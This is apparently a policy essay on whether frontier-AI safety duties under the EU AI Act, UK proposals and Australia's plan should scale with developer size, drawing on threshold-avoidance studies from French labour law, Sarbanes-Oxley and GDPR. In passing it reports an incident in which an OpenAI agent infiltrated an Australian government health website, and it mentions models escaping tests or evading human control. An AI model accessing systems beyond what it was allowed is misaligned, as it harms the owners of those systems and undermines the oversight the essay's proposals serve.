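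A provider therefore can't rebut the presumption by showing that it is poor. It has to show something about the model, for instance that a wasteful training run of 2 × 10^25 operations produced a mediocre result. The Act helps such a provider by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But a model that can break into a bank in 2026 will still be able to break into any bank that hasn't improved its defences by 2028, even if the model is far behind the frontier by then. A drafter should let developers rebut the presumption only with evidence about what the model can do, not about how far it trails its rivals.

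**Modifying another firm's model.** A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The firm in the previous section, which downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 2 × 10^25, would need to add more than 10^26 to become a provider. So the European rule doesn't cover it, and the American ones don't seem to either. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which would make the same firm a provider. A developer that discloses its training compute can therefore spare companies that modify its model a heavy set of duties.

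Under Recital 109 of the Act, a modifier's obligations should be limited to the modification, for example to adding to the existing documentation. That limit makes sense for documentation, but it is a poor reason to skip a safety assessment, since a small change can remove all of a model's safeguards.

### Where the provider's size enters

The Act uses size mainly to give relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Recital 109 says that compliance with the duties for general-purpose models should take "due account of the size of the provider" and that SMEs should have simpler ways to comply. For example, the Commission's template for the public summary of training content requires most providers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they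 scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. An SME need list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The 2025 Code of Practice explains how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its recitals say that simplified compliance, such as an exemption from some reporting commitments, should be possible for SMEs and for somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. The Act provides for this in Article 56, under which reporting commitments in codes should reflect differences in "size and capacity".

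Deadlines for reporting serious incidents do not vary with a signatory's size. Each signatory has two days to make its first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A small signatory must also analyse the same four dangers as a large one: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

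Outside evaluation comes closest to an exception. Signatories must normally have independent experts test the model as well as testing it themselves. If they searched early and found nobody qualified, they can go without the outside tests but must allow for the extra uncertainty. Any signatory can use this exception, though a small firm that can't attract evaluators will probably need it more often. The Code also excuses a signatory from outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. This second exception depends on the model's risk, so it is as open to Anthropic as to a start-up.

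The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, extended some of the Act's relief for SMEs to small mid-caps, which are firms with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The extension mostly concerns high-risk systems, and allows simpler technical documentation and quality-management systems scaled to the firm's size. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, published in November 2025, included no changes to Article 55.

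| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | What changes for a small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers, with an exception for open models | Simpler form |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All providers, with an exception for open models | Simpler form |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Simpler measures |
| Summary of training content | All providers | Shorter list of domains |
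| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Systemic-risk models only | Nothing in Article 55 |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Systemic-risk models only | Nothing in Article 55; lighter reporting possible under the Code |
| Serious incident reports | Systemic-risk models only | Nothing; same deadlines under the Code |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models only | Nothing in Article 55 |

Under the text, a small provider of a systemic-risk model is excused from some paperwork but from no substantive safety duty. A lawyer for such a provider could still argue that "adequate" cybersecurity means adequate for a firm of that size, and that recital 109 supports this reading. But a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 56 also requires the Code's measures for managing systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks, and it mentions their severity and probability but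 not the provider's finances.

The Act states the principle most clearly in Article 17, which covers quality management for high-risk AI systems. A provider may fit its quality management system to the size of its organisation, but must "in any event" respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" the Act requires. A drafter could add a similar sentence to any obligation for frontier models that scales with the developer's size.

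The definition of an SME suits AI less well. A laboratory with 100 staff, no sales and €3 billion in the bank counts as an SME, provided it has no large corporate owner, because a firm has to meet only one of the two financial tests. A firm also normally loses SME status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row. One that was an SME in 2023 and then grew as fast as Anthropic would have remained an SME until it closed its accounts for 2025. The damage is limited because the relief covers only paperwork, but the same definition would be dangerous if SMEs were exempt from testing.

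### The British proposal to grade by role and seriousness

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for one in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the firms and public bodies that use their systems. These deployers often have less power and money, and are less able to spot risks. The committee concluded that responsibility to prevent harm should belong to "those who are best able to do so".

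The committee therefore wants every firm in the supply chain to carry out due diligence, meaning the checks and precautions needed to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that how much a firm must do should depend on its role and the gravity of the risk. For example, a recruitment agency with twelve employees that buys software to rank applicants can't test the model for bias across thousands of CVs, but the developer can. The agency can check how its staff use the rankings and tell applicants about them. Mondaq notes that the committee also wants developers to give deployers enough information to do their own checks.

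Grading duties by role reduces the burden on most small firms, because they use AI systems rather than build them. It doesn't reduce the duties of a small firm that builds a dangerous system. The committee would require prior approval for any system with a high risk of harming human rights. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that it would also ban developing very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control. He adds that the committee thought the EU's Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for defining the due diligence duties.

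The committee addresses developers' resources only in its wish to avoid "unjustified burdens" on businesses, particularly, according to Mondaq, small and medium-sized ones. The phrase could refer to burdens that improve safety too little or to burdens that a firm can't afford. The committee was more explicit in its report on forced labour, where it recommended mandatory due diligence with lighter requirements for small and medium-sized firms, according to Linklaters' *Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes report on forced labour*. A bill based on the AI report would need to specify whether smaller developers also get lighter requirements, and for which duties.

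Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, quote Patrick Gibbs of Epiphany Dynamics, who warned of "compliance costs designed for a completely different category of company" and wanted a bill to distinguish between smaller and larger operators. His complaint is fair if a small firm has to produce the same documents as a large one. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women, because a woman wrongly rejected loses the job whatever the size of the company that built the tool.

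The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, noted that the deadline passed with no commitments. When ministers replied, they did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. They said they would keep the current framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

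A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had meanwhile proposed something closer to a positive duty on developers. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends combining targeted legislation with "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", and lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says the committee also wants reports of near misses and a regulator that can pause dangerous training. For now, the government relies on requests. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked the companies to cooperate with the Institute and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, has called for an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks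 and "quick to report incidents".

### Australia's plan for frontier developers

Australia has committed itself to legislation but hasn't yet decided whom to bind. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would impose mandatory safety and security protections on all "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. This plan is separate from the digital duty of care, which covers online services. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

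- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce them with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has published no bill, and it describes frontier AI only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman, a law firm, notes that the test for frontier AI could be based on compute, capability, revenue or something else. The announcement also doesn't define what counts as an incident or how fast "rapidly" is.

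The test for which developers the law covers will determine how much grading it needs. If Australia sets a revenue threshold as high as California's, only high-revenue companies will owe the six duties, and the law can require them in full. If Australia uses a capability test instead, the law may cover a laboratory of thirty people, and Parliament would then have to decide which of the duties a laboratory that small could perform in a reduced form.

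Part of the urgency comes from an incident in which an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, infiltrated an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and published the recommendations of a review of the incident on the same day as its plan. The recommendations include considering mandatory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents involving agents.

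The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose early advice shaped the plan, has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for developing and deploying AI. Because "risk-based" follows "proportionate", the phrase most naturally means that duties should grow with the danger, which gives little support to a developer that wants to do less because it has little money.

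The committee's recommendation on evaluators shows why a drafter will still have to consider developers' size. It envisages evaluators embedded in a laboratory, with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Three evaluators would make little difference at Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees. In a laboratory of thirty, they would equal a tenth of the workforce, and the staff who explained the systems to them would have less time to fix any faults the evaluators found. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of safety institutes. This arrangement could also help small developers, because one visit could satisfy several governments.

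The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. This protection would make a uniform reporting duty easier for small developers to accept, since a firm with few lawyers might otherwise delay its report until it had found legal help.

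### Whether frontier-only duties miss the commoner harms

Australia's plan and the American state laws concentrate on the most capable models, but most of the harms the British human rights committee describes don't require them. Its report mentions systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public without consent, all of which a modest model can do. In October 2025 a witness at a UK parliamentary hearing objected to the bill the government was then promising. The witness expected its scope, described as "tomorrow's models, not today's", to be too narrow to deal even with systems such as ChatGPT.

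Supporters of frontier-only duties can reply that other laws already cover the more common harms. Discrimination law applies to an employer that rejects women, whether a model or a prejudiced manager makes the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. A single regime for everything would also give its regulator too much to oversee. Ludlam and colleagues warn that one body covering every sector may lack the knowledge to judge both a hospital's system and a law firm's. By contrast, there are few frontier developers, and no older law deals with a stolen model or one that escapes its tests.

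The reply is stronger for severe dangers than for lesser ones, because the older laws mostly bind the deployer. If the recruitment agency's software is biased, the agency may have broken the law without being able to discover the fault, while the developer that could have found it has few legal duties to the applicant. A frontier statute doesn't have to solve that problem, but a government that passes one shouldn't claim that it does. The AI Act addresses the problem separately, through duties on high-risk systems that apply whatever the size of the underlying model. A country that wants only a short law could borrow Article 53's duty to inform downstream companies and apply it to every developer, since the duty costs little and makes the older laws more useful.

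### Sorting duties into fixed and scalable

The European approach suggests a general method. A drafter who has a list of proposed duties can sort them as follows.

1. Split each duty into its parts. "Evaluate the model for cyberattack capability" includes running the tests, acting on the result, writing it up, having an outsider repeat the tests, and running them again later.
2. Suppose that a small developer leaves out one part. If strangers could suffer severe harm as a direct result, that part belongs in the minimum duty, which every firm bound must perform in full.
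3. For each remaining part, work out what a small developer could do more cheaply and how much protection would be lost. Reduce the part only where the loss is slight.
4. Name the events that end the relief, such as a serious incident or a test that finds a severe capability.

Without the word "direct" in the second step, every part of a duty would end up in the minimum, because even a better-written report might occasionally prevent a disaster. Testing a model and withholding it if it fails prevent harm directly. A second opinion or an annual review mostly catches mistakes in the first attempt, so there is more room to vary it with the developer's size and resources.

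The fourth step ends a developer's relief when a test finds a severe capability, without waiting for the firm's accounts. This avoids the European problem of a firm that still counts as "small" through a year of very rapid growth.

| Duty | Minimum for every developer bound | What can shrink with size |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Prompt first notice to the authority | Length of the follow-up report and time to write it |
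| Known severe risks | Test for them, and withhold the model if safeguards fail | Nothing, though the state can supply tests |
| Security of model weights | Protection against the same thieves | How the developer organises it |
| Documentation | Tests run, results, and who decided what | Format, length and publication |
| Periodic review | Review after any change that could add danger | Frequency of routine reviews |
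| Outside audit | Independent check when a model shows severe capabilities | Scope, interval and who pays |

**Incident reporting** duties should not shrink for small developers, because the reports largely benefit others. If criminals find a way around one model's safeguards, the same trick may work on other models, and the authority can warn their developers only if it knows about the first case. A warning from a firm of eight is as useful as one from a firm of five thousand. The first notice also takes little work, since an engineer who discovers that someone has copied the model's weights can report it in four sentences. A full account of how the thief got in may take a large company a week and a small one a month, so a law can give small companies longer to provide it.

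Reporting rules are harder to set for near misses. These incidents can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, but they are common during testing, and a small team could spend its time reporting harmless glitches. It would make sense to require prompt notice of serious near misses, such as an agent that reaches an outside system, and to let small developers report the rest in a batch every few months.

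Known severe risks belong in the minimum duty because the victims' loss does not depend on the developer's size. A regulator should list these risks, as the EU's Code does with its four, so that a small firm doesn't have to work out for itself what to test for. Searching for dangers nobody has yet described requires researchers and open-ended experiments, and lawmakers could reasonably expect most of that work from the largest developers. This approach might miss a new danger that first appears in an unusual model from a small laboratory. A duty to report surprising test results would catch some of these cases without making the laboratory hire a research department.

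Some small developers will say that they can't afford even the listed tests. The state can reduce that cost while keeping the duty in place. Mondaq reports that the British human rights committee would require developers of powerful models to submit them to the AI Security Institute for testing. If the institute tested small firms' models free of charge, the firms would save money and the public would be just as well protected, although taxpayers would be subsidising those businesses. Large developers should pay for their own tests.

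Documentation can be scaled down further than most duties. A company with forty teams needs written procedures because its staff don't all know one another, while ten people in one room need fewer. But even a small developer needs a record, perhaps only two pages long, that shows an inspector after an accident what the developer tested, what it found and who approved the release.

**Routine reviews** can be less frequent for developers that change their models less often. A developer that alters its model every week might review its safeguards each quarter, and one that releases a single model a year might do so annually. Less frequent review works poorly for published weights, because a review after release comes too late to prevent much. The business committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as one of its ten gaps. Even the smallest developer should complete all its testing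 before such a release.

**Outside audit** is the most debatable of the scalable duties. Illinois requires audits only of large developers, but a small firm may need an audit more than a large one does. If the same twelve people build the model, test it and decide whether to sell it, nobody in the company is independent. A law could require an outsider to check the severe-risk tests before a small developer's first release, without the wider audit of management and internal controls that a large company needs. If no qualified auditor will take the job, the regulator or a public institute should do it. The EU Code instead lets the developer go without an outside check and allow for the uncertainty, but this leaves the least independent testers to judge how wrong they might be.

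People also disagree about whether **security** duties should vary with size. Theft of a model is dangerous whatever the developer's size, which is a reason to require the same protection from everyone, but the smallest firms can't guard their own networks day and night. They may be able to rent space in a data centre that does, and they have fewer employees to vet and fewer laptops to protect. The law should therefore specify which attackers a developer must be able to resist, such as a skilled criminal gang, and let the developer choose the method. A developer that can't afford any method that meets this standard would have to delay training the model.

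## Checking size thresholds against evidence

Opponents of exempting small developers expect firms to stay just under a threshold to avoid the duties above it, while supporters expect a law without exemptions to drive small firms out of the market. Economists have studied both effects in other industries, usually with records on thousands of firms.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many labour rules apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed staff information to the Labour Ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these rules cost, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

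In their model, a manager of ability α chooses how many workers, n, to employ at wage w. The manager's profit is

αf(n) − wn with up to 49 workers, and

αf(n) − τwn − F with 50 or more.

Here αf(n) is the firm's output, τ is the factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker, and F is a fixed cost. A manager who would otherwise employ 52 people may earn more by stopping at 49, while one who would otherwise employ 200 accepts the rules but hires slightly fewer people. As a result, unusually many firms have just under 50 workers, unusually few have just over 50, and there are fewer large firms than the pattern among small firms would predict. From the shortfall in large firms, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

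The estimated loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the loss therefore came from the rules interacting with rigid wages, which has no obvious equivalent in frontier AI. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained because they paid lower wages without bearing the cost of the rules.

Some of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, concluded that a significant proportion of firms deliberately under-report their staff. The peak at 49 appears in the figures employers declare to the tax authorities, but according to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, it disappears when researchers count employees from individual social security records. In its summary of the brief, *Do firms under-report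 their workforce as having 49 employees*, IPP therefore urges caution about cost estimates that assume firms fully comply once they reach 50. Garicano and colleagues say their results hold up when they allow for evasion, but it is safer to treat the 2.3% figure as a rough estimate.

An AI regulator that accepted developers' own figures would have the same problem. It could instead check training compute against the data centre's records, much as the French researchers checked tax declarations against social security data.

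France has since relaxed its thresholds with a 2019 law that delays many duties until a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. A similar rule would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic's revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2025, so it would be exempt until 2030.

### The $75 million line in American audit law

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts reliable, and an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the auditor's report for companies with less than $75 million of public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders. Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

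Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies tried to stay below the line. In an April 2008 draft, Gao and colleagues used 6,946 annual observations of companies with a market value of $150 million or less. They compared companies below the line with slightly larger ones, before the Act (1999–2001) and after it (2003–2005). The Act made companies below the line about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be under $75 million a year later. In the whole sample, 77% were under $75 million a year later.

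These companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC's rules measure public float on one day a year, at the end of the second financial quarter, and the companies also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter. An AI developer near a revenue threshold could similarly delay a large contract from December to January. Counting revenue over several years would make this harder, but the duties would then apply later to a fast-growing developer.

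A larger study, Dharmapala's *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (2016), supports the finding. He collected almost 161,000 reports of public float from 1993 to 2015. To estimate how many companies would have reported between $66 million and $75 million without the rule, he fitted a smooth curve to the numbers on either side of that range. He found 257 more observations than the 1,334 the curve predicted. There was no excess before the Act. He calculates that companies near the threshold behaved as if crossing it would cost them about $6 million in total over the years they could expect to stay below it.

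Neither study proves why the managers did it. They may have wanted to save money or to keep an auditor away from weak controls. Dharmapala's result held when he left out companies whose managers were especially well protected from shareholders, which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely. A regulator would face the same uncertainty about an AI developer that stops just short of a threshold, and the second motive would be much more worrying.

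The SEC made it harder to leave the regulated group than to enter it. Until late 2005, a company whose public float had passed $75 million could leave only if both its float and its revenue stayed below $25 million for two years in a row. An AI law could copy this, so that a developer whose revenue fell from $510 million to $490 million would not lose its duties one year and regain them the next.

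### What the audit exemption saved and cost

The outside audit cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a share of 2004 revenue. Among companies that filed the new reports, the smallest paid 1.14% and the largest 0.13%. But small companies that did not file them paid 0.79%, so most of the burden existed without the new reports. Filing was associated with an extra 0.35 percentage points for the smallest companies, still about six times the 0.06 points for the largest.

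A rule's early costs can be a misleading guide to its later costs. According to the abstract of a 2007 working paper, reproduced in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), Section 404 raised average annual audit fees from $370,700 to $882,300. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office found a median increase of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The data covered 96 companies in 2019–2023 and do not represent all companies. The contrast is still plausible, because in the early years auditors were scarce and nobody had settled how to do the work. Illinois may see the same pattern when its first AI audits begin in 2028.

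Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line as a natural experiment by comparing similar companies on either side of it, which had different obligations. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but on balance compliance reduced the market value of small firms. Investors evidently thought the rules cost those firms more than they were worth. Market value wouldn't show whether an AI safety rule was worth its cost, because it leaves out the benefit to strangers who might otherwise have been harmed.

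The exemption also had costs. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that it saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective and didn't fix the problems, which lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million. Not disclosing the problems also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. The two figures can't be added together, because a delayed fall is a different kind of loss. Every exempt company saved on fees, but the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that had misreported.

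This evidence is unusually useful for AI policy because the exemption removed only the outside check. Managers of small companies still had to assess their own controls, and some assessed them wrongly. A law that requires small AI developers to test their models but never requires an outsider to check the results would risk the same errors, and people outside the company would bear much of the loss.

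GAO's figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59%) non-exempt companies. All of these companies had already made errors, so the figures don't measure how often exempt companies make them. The exempt companies were also smaller, and small companies often have weaker controls for reasons unrelated to the exemption.

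Lawrence Cunningham, a professor of corporate governance who wants more companies exempted, doubts that the audits provide much warning. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, he told Congress that only 8% to 26% of the internal control reports preceding a major correction had identified the problem (Cunningham, 2025). He argues that companies design controls to be easy to audit rather than to work. An AI audit could fail in the same way if auditors counted signed forms and never repeated a test.

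In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt far more companies, so that only those with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would need the auditor's report, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of companies, with only 6.5% of total public float, would be exempt. Public float is roughly the amount that outside investors can lose, so the SEC can estimate how much of the potential loss its exemption would leave uncovered. A legislature that exempts AI developers by revenue can't make that calculation, because developers with 6.5% of the industry's revenue could account for much more than 6.5% of the risk.

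### Uniform duties and small firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives small firms only minor relief. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

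The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinized most. Weak early enforcement may partly explain the recovery. The study measured which suppliers websites chose, so it doesn't show that small suppliers couldn't afford to comply. A website that shares responsibility for a supplier's breach may prefer a famous supplier even if a small one follows the rules. Businesses buying AI models could behave the same way, so exempting small developers might not win them customers. An outside check that buyers trusted might help small developers more.

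Janssen and colleagues found a harsher effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which covered 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that launches of new apps fell by half. Many apps that disappeared had few users, so the fall in launches is probably the more important loss. It is also harder to see, because people don't complain about apps that were never launched.

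Britain's Online Safety Act prompted several small services to announce that they would close or to block British users. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum called LFGSS, announced that it would close the following March. Kitchen cited the personal liability of running a forum under a law whose fines can reach £18 million. A forum for hamster owners also announced its closure. In July 2025 Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating AI models, blocked British users and said it lacked the resources to comply.

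These cases show that operators were afraid, but not how much compliance would have cost them. Ofcom's codes recommend fewer measures for small, low-risk services, and the cycling forum made its announcement before Ofcom had enforced any of them. There is also no reliable count of closures to compare with the more than 100,000 services that Ofcom believes the Act covers. A scaled duty can evidently still frighten people if they learn the maximum fine before they learn what the duty requires. An AI regulator should therefore publish its guidance for small developers before their duties begin.

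Civitai is a harder case than the hamster forum because people had used models from the site to make sexual images of real people. Counting departures misses this difference, since Civitai's withdrawal may have both deprived British hobbyists of a useful service and removed a source of harm.

### Disputes over the count

A threshold based on user numbers depends on how "user" is defined. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has extra duties. In 2023 the European Commission designated Zalando, a German fashion retailer, as such a platform. Zalando sells its own stock as well as goods from other sellers, and argued that only people who used the part of its business for other sellers should count. It estimated that number at about 31 million by dividing its customers in proportion to sales, while the Commission counted all 83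 million.

In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando, holding that the Commission could count all 83 million of its users because the company couldn't identify which of them had seen other sellers' listings. Zalando said it would appeal. The ruling puts the burden of poor records on the firm that keeps them, which is sensible for AI too. If a developer sells its model through another company's app and can't say how many people used it there, the regulator should be able to count every user of the app.

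A week later, the Commission lost a case that Meta and TikTok had brought over their annual supervision fees, which depend partly on user numbers. The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in those decisions instead of in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers the legislature has given it. The companies didn't have to prove that the method was wrong. A drafter can prevent that kind of challenge by putting the counting method in the statute or expressly letting the regulator set it in individual decisions.

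### How far behind smaller developers are

Exempting small developers is safest if their models are well behind the frontier. The best available evidence compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading models overall. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated the gap at four to eight months.

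These estimates are about a year old, and the gap can widen or narrow whenever a company releases a model. They also measure openness rather than size, and large companies such as Alibaba and Meta have published open-weight models. A developer's models may perform better on well-known benchmarks than on practical work, which would make the gap look too narrow. Leading companies also use models internally before releasing them, so comparing released models probably understates the gap in what developers have.

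An average can also hide differences between skills. For example, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 performed differently at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. A regulator deciding whether to exempt Z.ai from cyber duties would need separate results for each skill, preferably from someone other than Z.ai.

How much a lag protects people depends on the danger. If a leading model finds a flaw in banking software in January, a model six months behind can find it in July, so banks have until then to fix it. That helps only if the banks get access to the leading model and act on what it finds. A six-month delay would protect people much less from a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than that.

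DeepSeek trained a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with relatively little computing. According to its technical report, published in December 2024, the final training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, so it understates the cost of starting such a company. Based on the model's published size and training data, I estimate that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American state laws and a third of the one in the EU's AI Act. The model performed close to the leading models of the time on many benchmarks, although that doesn't show it could have caused a catastrophe.

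The compute needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues examined more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the necessary compute halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At the central rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. The plausible range gives about 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which is all below the state laws' threshold.

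Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone attack a power grid. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement in efficiency appears only at large scale, so progress for small models has been much slower than earlier estimates implied. If they are right, a developer with little computing power gains less from new methods than the eight-month figure suggests.

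The price of using a model has fallen faster still. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. A company can cut these prices without making models cheaper to train. Usage prices matter more for misuse, because a criminal who can afford a thousand attempts may succeed with a model that usually fails.

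Together, the estimates suggest that low spending and low compute do not reliably indicate low capability, especially a year or two after a law sets its threshold. They are weaker evidence that small developers already pose catastrophic risks.

### How well the older evidence transfers

Dharmapala needed tens of thousands of observations to detect a few hundred unusual ones. Only a handful of firms train frontier models, so no statistical test will show whether they are clustering below a threshold. A regulator would have to look at each firm's decisions, for example by asking why a developer ended a training run early.

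Most frontier developers are also far from the state laws' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic earned that much about every three days in the third quarter of 2026 and could hardly shrink its annual revenue to that level. A smaller developer might have a reason to stay below the threshold, but not for long. Suppose that the duties above it cost $40 million a year and that the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue. The developer would then gain by staying at $500 million only if its revenue would otherwise be below $580 million, because above that the extra profit exceeds the cost of the duties. A firm whose revenue grows fivefold in a year goes from $500 million to $580 million in about five weeks.

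Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little performance, because performance improves slowly as compute grows. If frontier AI developers avoid any thresholds, they will therefore probably avoid these. The French study also suggests that only developers near a threshold would avoid it. In France, the main cost of the rules rose with every worker, so it affected large firms too. Testing a model, by contrast, costs roughly the same whatever the developer's revenue, so it gives a firm well above the threshold no reason to shrink.

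Avoiding a threshold would also do a different kind of harm. When a French firm stops at 49 employees, the economy loses some output, but an AI developer that stops just short of a compute threshold may still have a dangerous model, perhaps with nobody outside the firm checking it.

### Protecting incumbents or leaving a gap

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of AI to avoid competing with open-source models. On this view, regulation protects rich companies from challengers that can't afford to comply. The economist George Stigler had argued more generally in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit.

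The best evidence for this view comes from the GDPR studies and the audit fees that took a much larger share of small companies' revenue. That evidence concerns duties that applied to nearly everyone or costs that small firms actually paid, so it doesn't support the same charge against a law that binds only large developers. Under the French threshold, small firms gained at the expense of larger ones. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, although the law's heaviest duties would apply to Anthropic and not to its poorer rivals. Anthropic may have hoped to avoid a stricter law, but it was not raising its small competitors' costs.

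The opposing claim is that exemptions leave a dangerous gap. Ge and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that small firms make costly mistakes when nobody checks their work, and the estimates of capability suggest that such mistakes could matter in AI. The evidence does not include a case in which an exempt developer's model caused severe harm. A legislature that waits for one will have better evidence, but only after a disaster that the duty might have prevented.

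The two claims conflict less when a law requires a precaution without making the developer pay its full cost. Free state testing or a subsidized outside check would address much of the complaint about cost without repeating the mistake that Ge and colleagues found, but it would not help a developer whose model fails.

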